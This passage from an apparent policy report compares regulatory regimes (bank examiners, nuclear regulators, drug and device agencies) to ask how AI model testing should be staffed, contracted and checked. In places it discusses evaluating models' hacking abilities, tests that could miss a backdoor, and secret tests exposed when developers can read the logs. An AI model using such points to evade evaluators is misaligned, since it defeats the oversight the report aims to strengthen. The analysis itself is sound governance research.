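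*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners were more likely to raise a rating again. The banks in the rotation were mostly small and had started with good ratings, so the gap might be different at large or troubled banks.

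A tough examiner is not necessarily right, and Lucca worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of one of the federal regulators in the comparison. But leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure. Banks that got better ratings from the state than from the federal agency were also more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these links do not prove leniency caused the failures. They found no sign that stricter federal supervision reduced lending.

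Concern for the local economy seems to have influenced state examiners most. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 per cent wider. State examiners may have had the respectable motive of protecting jobs and lending, but it made them most lenient when banks most needed attention. Training and experience also mattered, and states that spent a larger share of their budget on training gave ratings closer to the federal ones.

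Measures of corruption in each state did not explain the gap. Fees might explain part of it. State agencies charge larger banks higher fees, while the federal agencies in the study did not charge for examinations, and state examiners were especially lenient with larger banks. But examiners might also be lenient with large banks because these banks employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily escape a strict state by changing their charter. The study cannot separate these explanations.

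The rotation itself made supervision softer. Before it began, federal and state agencies both oversaw these banks every year. Once the agencies began taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks under other regulators. A public network for AI testing could have the same problem if national institutes alternated, because a lenient one would be in charge part of the time. The European Medicines Agency avoids this by having two teams assess the same drug at once.

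### The revolving door

Officials often leave to work for the companies they regulated, a movement known as the revolving door. Researchers disagree about how the prospect of such a job affects an official's work. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrasts two views. Under the "quid pro quo" view, officials go easy on a company in return for a job later. Under the "regulatory schooling" view, companies hire former officials for what they know, so an official has a reason to become an expert in complicated rules and may have little to gain from leniency.

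Some of the clearest evidence of favouritism comes from patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves legal protection. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have offered them a job. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, which suggests that examiners were responding to their job prospects. The patents they granted to these firms covered more and, judging by how often later patents cited them, were of lower quality.

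Bank regulators seem to behave differently. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more of them left for banks when enforcement was strict. If they went easy on banks to win jobs, fewer should leave at such times. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that states whose examiners moved more often into finance had stricter ratings, possibly because those examiners were better at their work. But both studies looked at groups of regulators, so they could have missed an individual who did a favour for one bank.

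Two other studies fit the schooling view. *Revolving Door*, a law-review article, cites research finding that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had been more aggressive in enforcement if they later joined law firms that defended clients against the agency. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined financial companies that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. The companies' share prices rose by 0.6 per cent more than the industry average on the day the hire was announced, and the evidence pointed more to the value of the recruits' expertise than to special treatment.

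Officials appear to protect their chances of getting a private-sector job. Some US federal employees face limits on the work they can take after leaving government, but only if their base salary is above a certain level. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found a cluster of salaries just below that level, concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers. The cluster alone does not show that those employees were lenient. But according to Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, removing all the limits would increase leniency by almost 3 per cent, while tightening them would reduce the supply of public employees by only 0.14 per cent.

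Private testers face the same temptation. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that credit analysts showed some favouritism towards their future employers in their last year at a rating agency. Equity analysts gave more favourable forecasts to companies they were about to join and downgraded those companies' competitors. Ben Lourie, who studied the equity analysts, regards this as capture but stops short of calling it an exchange of favours.

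The type of job probably explains some of the disagreement. A patent examiner can help a particular firm by approving its application, whereas a government lawyer who later wants to defend clients against the government can best advertise their skill by winning difficult cases for the government. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the effects depend on the agency.

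AI testers resemble both in part. Their likely next employer is often the developer whose model they are judging, which puts them closer to the patent examiner. But developers also need people who can find flaws in their models, and a tester who has publicly reported serious flaws has shown that ability. The waiting periods already proposed for AI auditors would reduce the temptation for government testers too.

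### Applying the evidence to AI

There is a fairly strong case that developers should not choose their own testers. Illinois and the EU's code of practice both let them do so, much as Gujarat's old rules let plants choose theirs, and false reports were widespread in Gujarat despite its written safeguards. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the evaluators and pay them at a fixed rate.

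The regulator would not necessarily have to employ the testers. The auditors in Gujarat came from private firms both before and after the reform. The factory study compares private auditors with one another, and the bank study compares two kinds of public examiner. None of the three studies compares a public body with a private one on the same task, so they don't show whether a government institute would be more honest than a private evaluator with the same duties and a secure income.

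Gujarat's method would carry over best to AI tests with an agreed procedure and a clear score, such as how often a model breaks into a particular simulated network. A back-check might be easier for a model than for a factory, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can keep a copy of the exact model tested. The second team would need the same test settings and enough runs to allow for chance.

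Two honest testers can easily disagree about an unfamiliar risk because one has drawn out more of the model's abilities. If the regulator paid evaluators for matching the back-check, as in Gujarat, it could penalise the one that found more. Two weak tests might also agree while both missed a backdoor. It would make more sense to reward evaluators for finding problems that another team could reproduce.

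Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because there are few evaluators and most specialise, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as one certainly would inside an AI company. But the factory study found that returning auditors reported fewer problems. A regulator could assign the same organisation for several years but have it rotate the people it sends.

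Truthful reports cut pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to shut off a plant's power. An AI developer will have less reason to fix a problem if nobody can penalise it for not doing so. The Gujarat regulator could also use engineering colleges for back-checks, because they already knew how to measure the pollutants. To back-check a frontier AI evaluation, a regulator would need a second team about as skilled as the first, with no stake in the result.

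## Keeping staff who can judge a test

If an evaluator and a back-checker disagree about a model, someone at the regulator has to work out which is right. A regulator that buys all its tests may gradually lose the people who can do that. One that runs its own tests gives its staff more practice, but it has to recruit from the same small field as the developers, who can pay more. Nuclear regulators also compete with industry for scarce specialists, and they have written detailed advice on buying expertise without losing control of it.

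### The intelligent customer

In nuclear safety, an "intelligent customer" is an organisation that knows enough about technical work to recognise when it needs outside work, specify that work, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives this definition in *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), its guidance for inspectors who assess companies that run nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks much the same of regulators.

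In a 2013 guide on outside experts, the IAEA advised regulators to keep enough competence in each of their main functions to frame a request for advice and understand the answer. *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), the broader guide that replaced it, adds that a regulator should be able to operate "without depending on the immediate availability of external expert support". The IAEA accepts that a new regulator may rely heavily on outsiders at first, but expects it to become more self-sufficient as it matures.

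Suppose an AI regulator hires a security firm to find out whether a new model could break into a hospital's network. The firm can build a simulated network and run the model against it. Under the IAEA's approach, the regulator's own staff would still have four jobs:

- They set the question. They choose the kind of attacker to simulate, decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards, and say in advance how the result will affect their decision.
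- They supervise the work. If the model keeps failing because one of its tools is broken, they should find out while the firm still has time to fix it.
- They judge the answer. They read enough of the logs to tell whether the model was unable to break in or ran out of tokens first.
- They decide what to do about the model. The IAEA holds the regulator fully responsible for any decision it makes on an outside expert's recommendation.

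An intelligent customer does not have to be able to do all the work itself. ONR gives the example of a company that pays contractors to write a safety case, the argument that a nuclear site is safe. The company must be able to check the contractors' data and assumptions, challenge their reasoning and understand the limits of their analysis, but it need not know enough to do the detailed analysis. Similarly, a Federal Aviation Administration engineer could have questioned Boeing's one-in-a-thousand figure for the 737 MAX without repeating the whole hazard analysis. The engineer would only have needed to know where such figures normally come from.

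Judging a test is harder to separate from running one in AI. Much of the skill is in elicitation, and someone who has never tried to get an agent through a long hacking task may not notice that the token limit was too low. The IAEA also expects regulatory staff who review safety assessments to have experience with the techniques and tools involved. So an AI regulator's reviewers probably need some recent practice at running tests, even if contractors run most of them.

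### Depending on a few experts

The IAEA acknowledged in its 2013 guide that a regulator may be unable to find an expert with no potential conflict of interest, because the few people who know a subject have links to the industry. It advised regulators to watch such an expert's work closely and check the advice for bias. That takes more skill than checking the work of someone with no stake in the result. AI regulators face the same problem when they hire evaluators who also work for developers.

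A contractor can also lose the people who made it worth hiring. British reviewers of the IAEA's *Draft Safety Guide DS429* (2011) pointed out that competence often belongs to individuals and not to the firms that employ them. They did not want contracts to tie a regulator to a firm after its experts had left, and the IAEA expanded its advice on competence in response. The EU AI Office's contract for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks lasts three years, long enough for key people to leave.

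The same can happen inside the customer. ONR tells its inspectors to ask whether only one person has an essential skill and what the company would do if that person left. A public AI unit with one specialist in biological risks would have trouble answering the second question.

ONR says poor decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems building nuclear power stations at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland. It also cites the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. These cases show that careless outsourcing can be dangerous, but not how many experts a customer needs to keep.

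### Evidence from American government contracts

Some statistical evidence suggests that competent buyers get better results. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied US federal contracts for services and construction work, combining records of how each contract went with data on the competence of the office that managed it.

A simple comparison of good and bad offices could mislead, because a government may give its hardest contracts to its best staff. Those contracts might then run late despite good management. Decarolis and colleagues therefore used the deaths of certain types of employee. A death can make an office less competent for reasons that have nothing to do with the difficulty of its contracts. In simplified form, the calculation is

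effect of competence on delays ≈ change in delays after deaths ÷ change in competence after deaths.

"Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes" found that greater competence in US federal procurement offices caused significant and economically important reductions in delays, cost overruns and contract renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect. If the same is true of AI testing, a regulator would gain more from testers, lawyers and contract managers who work well together than from one brilliant tester.

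The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the office less competent. Grief or a temporary staff shortage could also cause delays, which would make competence look more important than it is. The results also cover time, money and renegotiation, and an AI evaluation could arrive on time and within budget and still miss a dangerous ability. The study therefore supports keeping competent buyers but does not show that they would catch a bad test.

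### France merges its experts with its regulator

Some countries give their nuclear regulator a technical support organisation, a separate body that supplies analysis but leaves decisions to the regulator. France had one until the end of 2024. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made the decisions, and its main source of technical advice was a public institute, the IRSN. The Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, traces the system to reforms that followed the Chernobyl accident and the health scandals of the 1990s.

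In early 2023 the government proposed merging the two bodies, to general surprise, according to the Sénat, the upper house. Deputies rejected the idea, but the government tried again with a bill that December. The committee version published by the Assemblée nationale dropped the article creating the new body, but the merger still became law in May 2024. On 1 January 2025 the two became the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), combining about 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials.

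The main argument for the merger was that France planned new reactors and its safety experts faced more work than ever. Supporters hoped a single organisation would pool its skills and work faster. ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, also argued that the old division had never been as clear as its defenders claimed. ASN had its own specialists in pressurised nuclear equipment and consulted six standing groups of experts, according to testimony at a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. He said a separate board would still make the decisions and the public would lose no transparency.

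Opponents of merging ASN and IRSN thought advice was more honest when it came from outside the body that had to act on it. The trade union CGT objected in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that the person who takes a decision should not control the assessment of its risks. IRSN published its opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN had departed from them. Lorino wrote that the French public's role in nuclear safety had grown over time, and warned that the merger could be a significant step backwards.

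This is a serious objection, because a manager who is being pushed to approve a reactor can pressure an expert in the same organisation before anyone writes anything down. ETSON, a network of European technical safety organisations, wants expert bodies to be able to suspend an assessment when they are pressured in this way (ETSON, 2013). A separate institute can probably suspend one more easily than a department can.

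But separation does not guarantee that the public will see the advice. In its 2013 guide, the IAEA advised that outside experts should not publish their results without the regulator's consent, though it thought regulators should generally make the advice public. An outside expert with no right to publish may be easier to silence than an employee whose report the regulator must release by law.

The French parliament tried to keep the benefits of the old system in the new one. Members of its science and technology office wanted ASNR's internal rules to separate expertise from decisions and to provide for publishing expert findings. They also wanted a scientific council and rules on ethics, according to the Assemblée nationale. ASNR presented its draft rules to these members before adopting them.

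### The first two years of ASNR

In March 2026 ASNR (2026) described itself as fully operational. Its director general, Olivier Gupta (2026), reported in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* that it had set up a single emergency centre and settled how it would publish expert opinions. It was still bringing together the two old computer systems and did not yet have a scientific council. In June 2025 managers had agreed on principles for reorganising the technical departments, but they did not plan to present the new structure to staff representatives until spring 2026. More than a year after the merger, ASNR had still not finished combining the teams whose cooperation was a main reason for it.

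The government also wanted ASNR to save €13.8 million in 2026, arguing that ASNR no longer needed the extra money it had received for the merger. In November 2025 a Senate committee replied in Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025) that the merger had cost an estimated €8.1 million, that some of the costs would continue until 2028, and that nobody had presented the reform as a way to save money. The committee feared that ASNR would have to cut research, and proposed restoring €10 million.

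These accounts come from ASNR's management and from politicians examining its budget, so they provide little evidence of whether its safety reviews have become faster or its experts less candid. ASNR was required to give parliament a second report on the reform in 2026, and foreign regulators are due to examine it in 2027.

ASNR still buys some expertise. In October 2026 it invited independent firms to bid to review the power company EDF's environmental impact study for two planned reactors at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). Even with about 2,000 staff, the regulator evidently lacks some of the skills it needs, or enough available people who have them.

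Other countries have kept some technical work in separate organisations. Germany has an expert organisation, GRS, which advises the federal government on reactor safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs its own reviewers and also commissions research from the Energy Department's national laboratories. The laboratories have equipment that would be expensive to duplicate, but the department also promotes nuclear power. The IAEA lists this kind of link as a possible conflict of interest.

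A government could similarly merge an AI testing institute with an AI regulator to put the testers and the legal powers in one place. France's experience suggests the reorganisation could take well over a year. That would be a long interruption in AI testing, where results can go out of date within months.

### Competing with developers for staff

The IAEA recommends paying regulators enough to support their independence and authority in dealing with the companies they oversee. Pay affects more than recruitment because an engineer may find it harder to challenge a company's expert who is much more senior and better paid. France's bill to merge ASN and IRSN included an article on raising pay at both.

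Pay is a particular problem in AI, as Kai Zenner's warning about experts leaving for industry suggests, and a small budget makes it hard to offer more. The FAA estimated that extra certification staff would cost $180,000 each. At that rate, CAISSI could employ about 55 people on its $10 million a year if it spent nothing on computing. If competition with developers raised the cost to $500,000 a person, it could employ only 20.

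A government can pay a supplement for scarce skills without raising every official's salary. But higher pay would not have solved CAISI's most visible staffing problem, which was that the government fired one of its directors. The British AI Security Institute has recruited leaders from developers, which shows that some senior people are willing to move into government. It doesn't show how many less senior testers have left government for developers.

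High turnover quickly reduces experience. If a team stays the same size and loses a share *t* of its staff each year, regardless of how long they have been there, the share with at least *n* years' experience settles at

(1 − *t*)ⁿ.

Staff at California's air regulator needed four to five years to master some diagnostic systems. If a team had the European Medicines Agency's annual turnover of 3.9 per cent, about 85 per cent of its staff would have at least four years' experience. If turnover were 25 per cent, about 32 per cent would. AI testers may learn their job faster, and a recruit who has just left a developer may know more about the newest models than a colleague who has been at the regulator for five years. The recruit would still have to learn about the regulator's private tests, legal powers and past mistakes.

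The IAEA recommends training and career development to keep turnover down. It also suggests seeking advice from recently retired regulators, though frontier AI oversight is too new to have many.

### Secondments and moves to industry

Borrowing staff can be quicker than recruiting them. ONR prefers direct employment but lets a nuclear company count seconded staff, and contractors who work as part of its own organisation, towards its essential expertise. The company must show that it will always have enough competent people available, and that secondees cannot all return to their employer unless there are arrangements to replace their skills. An AI regulator that borrowed its whole hacking team from a national cybersecurity agency would need a similar guarantee, because the agency could recall them all at once during a major cyberattack.

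A secondee from a developer would know how the company trains and tests its models, but would probably expect to return there. The regulator could have the secondee train its staff but take no part in decisions about the developer.

Permanent moves between regulators and companies raise the same concern about favouritism as other forms of the revolving door. Gupta still considers them essential in a field with few specialists, because they spread technical knowledge and a culture of safety through the industry. ASNR set up an ethics commission in December 2025, partly to advise on individual moves. A ban on later jobs in industry would protect impartiality, but it could discourage people from joining the regulator.

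### Whether testers stay for the testing

The experience of other public bodies gives little support to a common argument for in-house testing, that good researchers will stay at a regulator only if they can run experiments themselves. The argument is plausible, since someone who enjoys finding flaws in models may not want to spend years supervising contracts.

Few of the European Medicines Agency's staff leave, although they mostly organise assessments that others carry out. They may get fewer tempting offers than AI researchers do. The vehicle laboratory at Ann Arbor offers plenty of practical work but still lost staff during the federal cuts of 2025. People have also left CAISSI, although it tests frontier models. Practical work is not enough to keep a team together when its funding or leadership is unstable.

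A fair comparison would look at people with similar skills and pay, some who run tests and some who supervise contractors. Public AI bodies could collect the evidence by recording what departing staff worked on, where they went and how much more they would earn in their new jobs.

The stronger reason to let staff run tests is that it keeps their judgement up to date, which does not require them to run every test. A reviewer who regularly repeats part of a contractor's evaluation, with a higher token limit or a different set of tools, gets practice with the newest models and may also find that the contractor's result was too low.

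## Which arrangement is faster

Repeating part of a contractor's evaluation takes time, and an AI developer may release the model before the reviewer has finished. A regulator's speed can mean how long it takes to decide one ordinary case, how well it copes when many cases arrive at once, or how soon it can carry out a new kind of test. An arrangement can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

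### Deciding one case

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own staff review new drugs, has long been faster than the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which relies on national agencies. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the median first review took 303 days at the FDA and 366 at the EMA, according to *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012). BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada* gives total review times, which include the additional rounds some drugs need. PharmTech's *Study Compares Regulatory Review at FDA with EMA* (2017) covers the next five years, and *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* (Bujar, Dalla Torre di Sanguinetto and colleagues, 2023) gives later figures.

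| Period of approval | FDA, median days | EMA, median days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | 322 | 366 | BioCentury |
| 2011–2015 | 306 | 383 | PharmTech |
| 2019–2021 | 244 | 428 | Bujar and colleagues |

The sources may not all count new drugs in the same way, so small changes from one row to the next mean little. The FDA's review times also varied widely around the medians. It approved the cancer drug Gleevec in under 80 days, but some reviews lasted nearly four years. In the first of these periods, the FDA approved only 62 per cent of applications in the first round, compared with 96 per cent at the EMA, according to RAPS (2012).

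Bujar and colleagues split the approval time into steps, which helps to show how much of the gap comes from the network. Between 2019 and 2021, the EMA's median approval time was 184 days longer than the FDA's. But the regulators' own time on scientific assessment differed by only 34 days (218 at the EMA and 184 at the FDA). Companies took a median of 130 days to answer the EMA's questions, and the European Commission took another 57 to turn the EMA's recommendation into a legal decision. Together these come to 221 days, more than the 184-day gap, mainly because the FDA spends longer checking an application before the assessment starts.

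The assessors' own work therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. The Commission's step comes from EU law and would remain even if the EMA employed every assessor. It is less clear whether the companies' 130 days result from using a network. FDA reviewers ask questions throughout a review and keep working while the company answers, whereas the EMA sends its questions in batches and stops the clock until the company answers. A network may need batches because assessors in several countries have to agree on the questions first.

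Fees and deadlines do not easily explain the gap. Both agencies charge companies fees, and the EMA has the shorter formal deadline, at 210 days compared with about 300 at the FDA for an ordinary drug. The FDA's drug centre met the goals in its fee law 96 per cent of the time in 2025, according to RAPS.

Priorities seem to matter more than the arrangement. BioPharma Dive attributes the FDA's lead in 2011–2015 to faster reviews of drugs for cancer, blood disorders and rare diseases. Between 2021 and 2025 the FDA used at least one expedited procedure for 75 per cent of new drugs and the EMA for 36 per cent, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). EMA's *Key figures in 2025* puts the average time from the start of assessment to the Commission's decision at 421 days, but at 209 for drugs under accelerated assessment, although the same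 network handled both. This comparison makes the accelerated procedure look faster than it is, because the EMA can move an application back to the ordinary timetable, and the applications that stay accelerated are the easier ones.

Even when both agencies used an expedited route for cancer drugs, the EMA took a median of 419 days and the FDA 214, as *FDA first to global follow-on* reports. Some European routes let a company apply with less complete evidence but do not shorten the timetable.

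Switzerland shows how much procedure can affect speed when a single national agency does the work. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, was slower overall than the EMA in 2019–2021, taking a median of 447 days to approve a product, although its scientific assessment took only 194. Swissmedic and companies spent much of the remaining time negotiating the wording of the product information. Swissmedic began commenting on the wording earlier and gave companies less time to reply. Its median approval time fell from 520 days in 2019 to 392 in 2021, while its scientific assessment time hardly changed. Some of the study's authors work for Swissmedic, and the agency also made more use of fast-track and international reviews in those years, so the new procedure may not explain all of the improvement.

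Swissmedic also shares some reviews with other regulators, and this has not slowed it down. In 2025 its median time for all new drugs was 413 days, compared with 448 at the EMA. For cancer drugs that it reviewed alongside the FDA and others, its median was 321 days. Regulators probably choose promising drugs for these joint reviews, so the figures do not prove that sharing saves time.

A network uses more experts for each case. In March 2025 the EMA began a two-year trial in which one lead assessor instead of two handles simpler applications for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* describes the aim as making the best use of the network's expertise. Using one lead assessor could help the network take on more cases, even if each takes as long as before.

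### Whether deadlines make drugs less safe

A deadline may speed up a decision but make it worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its legal deadlines were more likely to have safety problems once on sale. Carpenter and other colleagues published similar results in 2012.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 results. They found errors in the data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, a drug with an unclear safety record might keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also cause more harm later, even if nobody rushed. After they corrected the data and added such factors to the analysis, the link between time pressure and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

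Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked instead at dates that have no legal force. They found that December approvals were about twice the average for other months in the United States, and almost three times the average in a group of other places, including the EU. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. Differences between the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain a pattern that follows national holidays. Cohen and colleagues think that officials hurry to finish pending work before these dates.

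Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of side effects, including deaths. The pattern held after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the type of disease and the size of the market, and drugs approved in December did not seem harder to review. But reports of side effects are incomplete, and widely used drugs get more of them. The data also leave out the benefits of earlier approval to patients, so they cannot show whether the rush did more harm than good.

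The dispute over the FDA's legal deadlines is unresolved, but the holiday pattern gives some reason to worry about hurried reviews. A network would not obviously prevent them, since the European figures include the EMA and several national agencies. An AI evaluator faces similar pressure to hurry from the developer's release date.

### Absorbing a surge

A network of private testers can be slow to build, even though private organisations should be able to expand faster than a government department. When the EU tightened its medical device rules, it raised its standards for notified bodies and required them to qualify again. There were 78 notified bodies in 2012. At the end of 2020 only 18 had qualified under the new rules, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The number reached 36 in 2022 and 52 in 2025. These counts exaggerate the loss of capacity if the larger bodies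 qualified first, but manufacturers had far fewer to choose from.

Meanwhile, McCarty (2022), in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*, reported that more than 17,000 certificates under the old rules would expire by the end of 2024, and that outstanding applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. The EU avoided shortages by changing the law to extend the deadline, which gave the testers time to catch up.

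Notified bodies have since made progress. By February 2026 they had received about 33,000 applications under the new rules and issued about 18,000 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The difference does not measure the queue, because one application can lead to several certificates and manufacturers withdraw some applications. But in the previous 12 months they had issued about 5,800 certificates and received about 4,400 applications, so the queue may be shrinking, although a few bodies changed how they count.

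A new certificate still takes a long time. In Team-NB's survey, 48 per cent of answers gave an average of 13 to 18 months, and another 22 per cent gave a longer one. More assessors would shorten only the notified bodies' share of the time, which was 42 per cent according to the *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Manufacturers accounted for the other 58 per cent. Incomplete applications were also the most common reason for refusal.

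Private capacity can also shrink. In 2025 Team-NB's members had 8 per cent fewer employees assessing devices and 21 per cent fewer outside contractors. It was the first fall in employees in more than ten years, and it came as growth in new certificates slowed. Notified bodies may have been adjusting to a lighter workload, which would make commercial sense, but they have fewer people to handle the next surge in demand.

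The European Central Bank (ECB), which leads banking supervision in the eurozone, arranges extra help before it needs it. In January 2026 it signed framework contracts with consultancies that help to inspect banks. These contracts set the terms on which the ECB can later order work. The ECB and the national authorities decide who joins each inspection team, and the consultants carry out particular tasks. Some examine the mathematical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

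The European Central Bank's *Expert assessments for on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2026) ranks 13 winners for inspections of banks' business models. The ECB normally awards orders according to this ranking, so it need not hold a new competition for each one. The contracts last three years and continue for a fourth unless the ECB decides otherwise. Together, the twelve categories of work can cost up to €106 million over four years, or about €26 million a year. That is almost nine times the yearly value of the EU's contracts for AI testing, if those run for three years.

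An AI regulator with similar contracts could call in testers within days of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But the ECB can choose among many firms, while a handful of specialists do most frontier AI evaluation. If all of them were busy with a developer's next release, a contract would not make more testers available. The ECB's list also includes Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, which sell services to banks, so a regulator that hires testers this way needs to check carefully for conflicts of interest.

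### Learning a new kind of test

An AI tester may need a new test because the latest model has solved the old one, whereas a drug reviewer can use much the same statistical methods for years. The British AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, its simulated company network, but needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it.

If a test takes five months to build and a developer releases an important new model every two or three months, a team that starts building the test when it first sees a new ability may finish about two models later. OpenAI, for example, had rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking risk by early September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

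A contractor with a finished network could have run the same test as quickly, so the four days don't clearly show that in-house testing is faster. The institute had a head start because it could build the network without waiting for a client's order.

The EU's route has more steps. The Commission was planning its tender for AI testing in 2025, and FAR.AI announced in 2026 that it would lead one of the contracts. The contractors must also agree on scenarios and thresholds with the AI Office before they build new tests. If building one took as long as Zero Energy, more than a year could pass between the plan and the first result. Much of that delay comes from hiring the contractors, which the Commission should not have to repeat for every test while the contracts last. Adapting existing tests, as SecureBio plans to do, would also save time.

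Once a test exists, its running time depends on the method. The 12 successful attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra must have taken more than 120 hours in total, given a median of 15.4 hours and a fastest time of just over 5. The institute completed them in four days, or 96 hours, so it must have run some at the same time. More computing power can therefore shorten this kind of test. It does much less to shorten a study of human volunteers, such as RAND's hacking trial, which took about eight months from its start to publication.

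AI agents now run many tests, but people still have to judge the results. The agents that METR and Redwood Research used to search OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face break-in were often unreliable.

Agents could probably help build tests too, since the models in Zero Energy built and repaired their own hacking tools. Human experts would still have to check that a new test network had no accidental way in. A regulator would also have to avoid running a secret test on any model whose developer could read the logs.

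### Waiting for access

Some delays would be the same whoever employed the testers. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, well short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Even a much larger team could not have built a network like Zero Energy in that time.

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute. A legal right to test the models might have helped the institute, but more engineers would not have.

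Legal powers also bring delays. More than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the European Commission had not announced an evaluation of its own. The AI Act requires it to ask for documents before an evaluation that checks compliance, but not before one that investigates a systemic risk, so the law explains only part of the delay. The Commission may also have lacked the staff to run one.

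Companies also influence how long the public waits for a drug. For the new drugs that Switzerland approved in 2025, companies had applied there a median of 569 days after their first application elsewhere, which is longer than the Swiss review itself. A drug company that applies late or answers slowly delays its own sales, whereas an AI developer that is slow to give evaluators access can still release its model on the planned date, leaving them less time to test. The EMA avoids losing review time by stopping the clock while it waits for a company's answers. An AI regulator could do the same only if the law barred release until the test was finished.

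## Dividing the tests between the regulator and outsiders

A small regulator could not run every test itself, even if the law barred a model's release until testers had finished. It would have to decide which tests to keep and which to give to outsiders. Stein and colleagues offer a rule for this, based on the nine auditing regimes they compared.

### The three-step rule

The regulator first asks how critical a test is. A test is more critical if a failure could badly harm people outside the company, if the risk is uncertain, if the tester must handle sensitive information, or if the company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical tests need an independent tester, either a public body or a private auditor appointed by one.

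Next, the regulator asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them. Private firms have an advantage when there are many similar tests to run. A public body can do more of the testing itself when an industry has only a few companies, as frontier AI does. Finally, the regulator picks the kind of tester that suits both answers.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in critical AI tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms would audit developers' governance and security and run most black-box tests. Public bodies would accredit these firms, set quality standards and penalise bad work.

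Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on seven factors, using rough proxies such as the number of Google News results to measure public concern. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio-frequency devices both averaged 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86, almost the whole range. Under the rule, public bodies would therefore run AI tests only if the regulator already believes the risks are serious.

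The study also measures who audits but not how well. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions. Aviation shows the weakness of that assumption. They rank it among the industries with the most public involvement in auditing, but the FAA failed to understand the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

Older industries are also an imperfect guide because, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out, AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure than they do in drug trials or aircraft certification.

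*Frontier AI Auditing* gives private firms a larger role, with auditing "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". This is partly because governments already control regulation, law enforcement and national security policy, so making them the main auditors too would concentrate oversight in one place. But the paper also cites the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients, and there are only a few frontier AI companies to audit. The worry about concentrated power is a good reason to have more than one tester, but the second could be another public body.

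### How many testers a regulator needs

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large economy could need hundreds of people to audit AI. In one method, they divide the number of audit staff at an American regulator by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then multiply the result by the revenue of the American generative AI industry, which was about $25 billion in 2024.

| Area of regulation | Audit staff counted | Industry revenue, $ billion | Staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
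|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 250–400 |
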